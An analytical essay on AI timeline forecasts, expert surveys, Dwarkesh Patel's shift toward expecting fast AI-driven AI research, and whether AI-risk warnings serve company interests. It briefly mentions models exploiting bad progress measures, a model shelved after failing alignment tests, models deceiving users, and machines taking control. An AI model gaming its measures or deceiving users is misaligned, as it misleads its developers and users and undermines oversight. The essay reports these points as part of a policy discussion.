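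Many of the best-known claims can't go in such a table. Marcus's March 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* set no date by which its claim could be checked. LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). If human-level AI arrives next year, LeCun can say that developers did more than scale up. The same article quotes Amodei's statement that AGI "could come as early as 2026". With less than a month of 2026 left, AGI looks unlikely to arrive this year, but that wouldn't prove Amodei wrong, because he said only that it "could".

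Both sceptics have also made testable predictions. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet, which Marcus might have lost. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that within three to five years nobody sensible would use a language model as the central part of an AI system. The deadline for that prediction falls between 2028 and 2030.

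Of these two open predictions, Marcus's looks more likely to prove wrong, because present systems may already be close to handling the film, the novel and the proofs, though they are nowhere near the kitchen task.

People who worry about AI have underestimated it too. In early 2022 Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. AI got there in July 2025. One common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better:

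- Yudkowsky, taking his figure as 16 per cent: (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71
- Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85
- Somebody who knew nothing and said 50 per cent: (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25

One question isn't enough to rank forecasters, since events with an 8 per cent chance do sometimes happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions, now settled, from a 2022 tournament. But participants there also underestimated AI's progress on several benchmarks, and the superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy on other subjects, underestimated it most.

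*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. A steady 6 per cent chance each year adds up to about 60 per cent over fifteen years (1 − 0.94¹⁵), so the experts in effect considered success by the end of 2026 unlikely.

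These surprises are a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in mathematics and other verifiable tasks. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, where progress has been less dramatic. Track records can't show who is right about human extinction, the most important forecast, because people could record failed predictions but nobody would be left to record a correct one.

### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

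On the Limitless Podcast, Patel once put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 per cent. He also spent about a year and a half arguing that models were less useful than they looked because they couldn't learn on the job. On 13 November 2026 he announced that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

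Patel found AI's progress in mathematics most persuasive. He says that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, struggled with school competitions in 2024 and reached the Olympiad gold standard in 2025, and that one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel counters that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability.

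He then argues that AI research suits such a system better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, so they value one good new concept more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, and care less about why it works. Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. They already knew about attention, its central mechanism, and one of his friends at an AI company thinks somebody could have combined the pieces two years earlier. A tireless system that had read everything might find many such combinations.

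A reader, Cindy Wu, replied that choosing the right measure of progress is most of the work, because models learn to exploit a bad one. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that good measures exist, such as loss on unseen text. Others might be how fast a system masters a new video game, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods invented for one task often help with others, as the transformer did after it was developed for translation.

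This argument is strong for AI research that resembles TasteVal, but less convincing for research that resembles the shadow evaluations.

Patel also cites a study he paid for, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better network designs in pre-training (the text-prediction stage) between 2019 and 2026. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered text and generated artificial text, which they can do without help from other professions. This answers only part of the objection about data that Patel himself used to make, because the hundreds of experts he said developers hire for each skill work on later stages of training.

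He changed his mind about less than the headline suggests. He still calls GPT-6 "narrow intelligence", because it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. He agrees with sceptics about what today's systems lack, but disagrees with them about how long automated research would take to provide it.

Other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks, but they were often responding to the same evidence and to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent judgments would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many of the changes as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, says Patel's interview with Christiano added to his reassessment.

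### What the surveys asked

The survey that sceptics quote most was published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 people surveyed, 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research; about a fifth were students.

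Two surveys from 2026 seem to point in other directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel polled between 20 April and 11 May. *The AI expectations gap*, by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, compares Anthropic's staff with the American public in August.

| Survey | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
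| AAAI, published March 2025 | Mostly academic AI researchers | Whether scaling up current approaches will yield AGI | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | When AI will outdo 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so before 2100 | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) |
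| Anthropic, August 2026 | 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff | Whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults and 91% of staff expect it |

Someone could give the majority answer in every row without contradicting themselves. They might think that scaling alone won't produce AGI, that some new method will produce it around 2050, and that a system with uneven abilities will make a brilliant discovery in chemistry long before then.

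The AAAI question specifies a method but no date, so the result supports the claim that this method won't lead to AGI, but not the claim that AGI won't come soon. The result also depends on what respondents took "current approaches" to mean. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which some respondents may have counted as a current approach and others not. It is also uncertain how many people the 76 per cent represents, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 36 per cent chose hype. If the share for AGI was between those, the 76 per cent represents roughly 130 to 200 people. AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* warns of this self-selection in its own results, where 79 per cent of those who answered disagreed that public perception of AI matched reality.

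The respondents also treated AGI as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, although 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. The survey is a useful record of what a mostly academic group of researchers thought in early 2025, before nearly all the results that changed Patel's mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a much harder test. To count, a system must be on sale, beat those professionals on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date by years.

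The 2050 median is also conditional on the milestone arriving this century, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. On that condition, experts gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a rough overall chance of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 50 per cent by about 2057. This is a much slower forecast than Patel's, but a one-in-five chance within thirteen years is still reason to take the subject seriously. On a separate question, experts gave an average 11 per cent chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to the rise of humans.

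AI progress was already overtaking some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. The survey asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and all three groups, including the public, gave medians between 3 and 4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, METR had measured a Claude model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

In Anthropic's surveys, staff and employed US adults answered mostly the same questions, so who was surveyed matters more than how the questions were worded. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that staff expected AI to be able to do an average of 75 per cent of their own working hours by 2030, compared with 28 per cent among employed US adults. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, and in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected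 higher unemployment.

Staff at AI companies may expect more because they see unreleased models, because many of them do work that AI is good at, or because optimists apply for jobs there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Barfield quotes, suggests the last explanation for the gap between companies and academics. Researchers who think language models are a dead end also have a good reason to stay at universities. The surveys can't separate these explanations, so neither group's answer should be treated as neutral.

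### Who gains from the warnings?

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that talk of AGI sustains investment in chips and data centres. If AGI always seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying and governments have an excuse to wait. The institute sees a precedent in the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, a billion-dollar US government programme that sought broad advances in AI and failed by its own standards. It thinks warnings of extinction also help the industry by making flawed products seem all-powerful and encouraging a race with China.

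Kristian Kersting, a German AI researcher, told AFP that companies present their technology as "so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on them. James O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, 2025) that prophecies of superintelligence make one future seem inevitable and draw attention away from harms that people already suffer. El Louadi calls the warnings an "ideological distraction" from surveillance and concentrated power. On this view, money goes to imaginary dangers, the largest companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and the public accepts present harms to avoid an apocalypse.

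The claim about investment is convincing, since a company that promises to automate most work can justify spending that a maker of chatbots could not. The claim about distraction is partly testable, and the best test so far went against it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The experiments measured only public opinion, though, and legislators have limited time, so attention to existential risk could still displace their work on immediate harms.

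If the critics are right about the companies' motives, the companies' warnings are nearly worthless as evidence of danger, though the motives don't make the warnings false or turn them into evidence of safety. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent belief that superintelligence is a serious danger, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a company would issue a warning with 90 per cent probability if the danger were real, and 80 per cent if it weren't, because warnings sell, its warning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8 and raises the belief only to about 11 per cent. If an independent scientist would warn with 60 per cent probability if the danger were real and 10 per cent if it weren't, the scientist's warning multiplies the odds by six and raises the belief to 40 per cent.

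Many warnings have come from people who don't sell AI. According to AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety, Alan Turing said in 1951, before there was an AI industry, that we should expect machines to take control. Yoshua Bengio, a professor and one of the most cited scientists in the field, has also warned of the dangers. Campaigners raise donations and authors sell books, so they may gain from giving warnings, but that money doesn't come from sales of AI. According to the same chapter, it is doubtful that companies benefit from a story in which their technology ends humanity.

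A statement organised in November 2026 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, is harder to explain as marketing. About three weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the signatories called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. If warnings were only advertising, the people who issue them would be unlikely to attack the company best known for them just before its share sale.

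But the accusation partly supports the critics, because a company that races to build something it calls dangerous gives people reason to doubt its sincerity. Anthropic might sincerely believe that a careful company should get there before a careless one, but that belief would also be very convenient for it. Steven Pinker also signed, although he has long argued that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, so a signature is poor evidence that somebody expects superintelligence to kill us.

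OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up a planned release. It had intended to release the model in October 2026, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). A company that only wanted to look powerful could have released the model with a public warning about its dangers. However, the sacrifice was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and a model that deceives its users is a bad product regardless of extinction risk. Christiano's position is similar evidence. He sits on OpenAI's board, yet Patel reports that he wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets from theft.

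People can also have an interest in denying the danger. A company that sells AI may want to avoid regulation, and LeCun has founded a company to build the alternative to language models that he recommends. President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September 2026, according to the Associated Press. By early November he said he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A president who wants fast growth and a lead over China has an interest in playing down the risk, just as a company seeking investment has an interest in playing up its product. But neither that interest nor his softer tone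 in November shows that he was wrong in September or that the danger had grown since.
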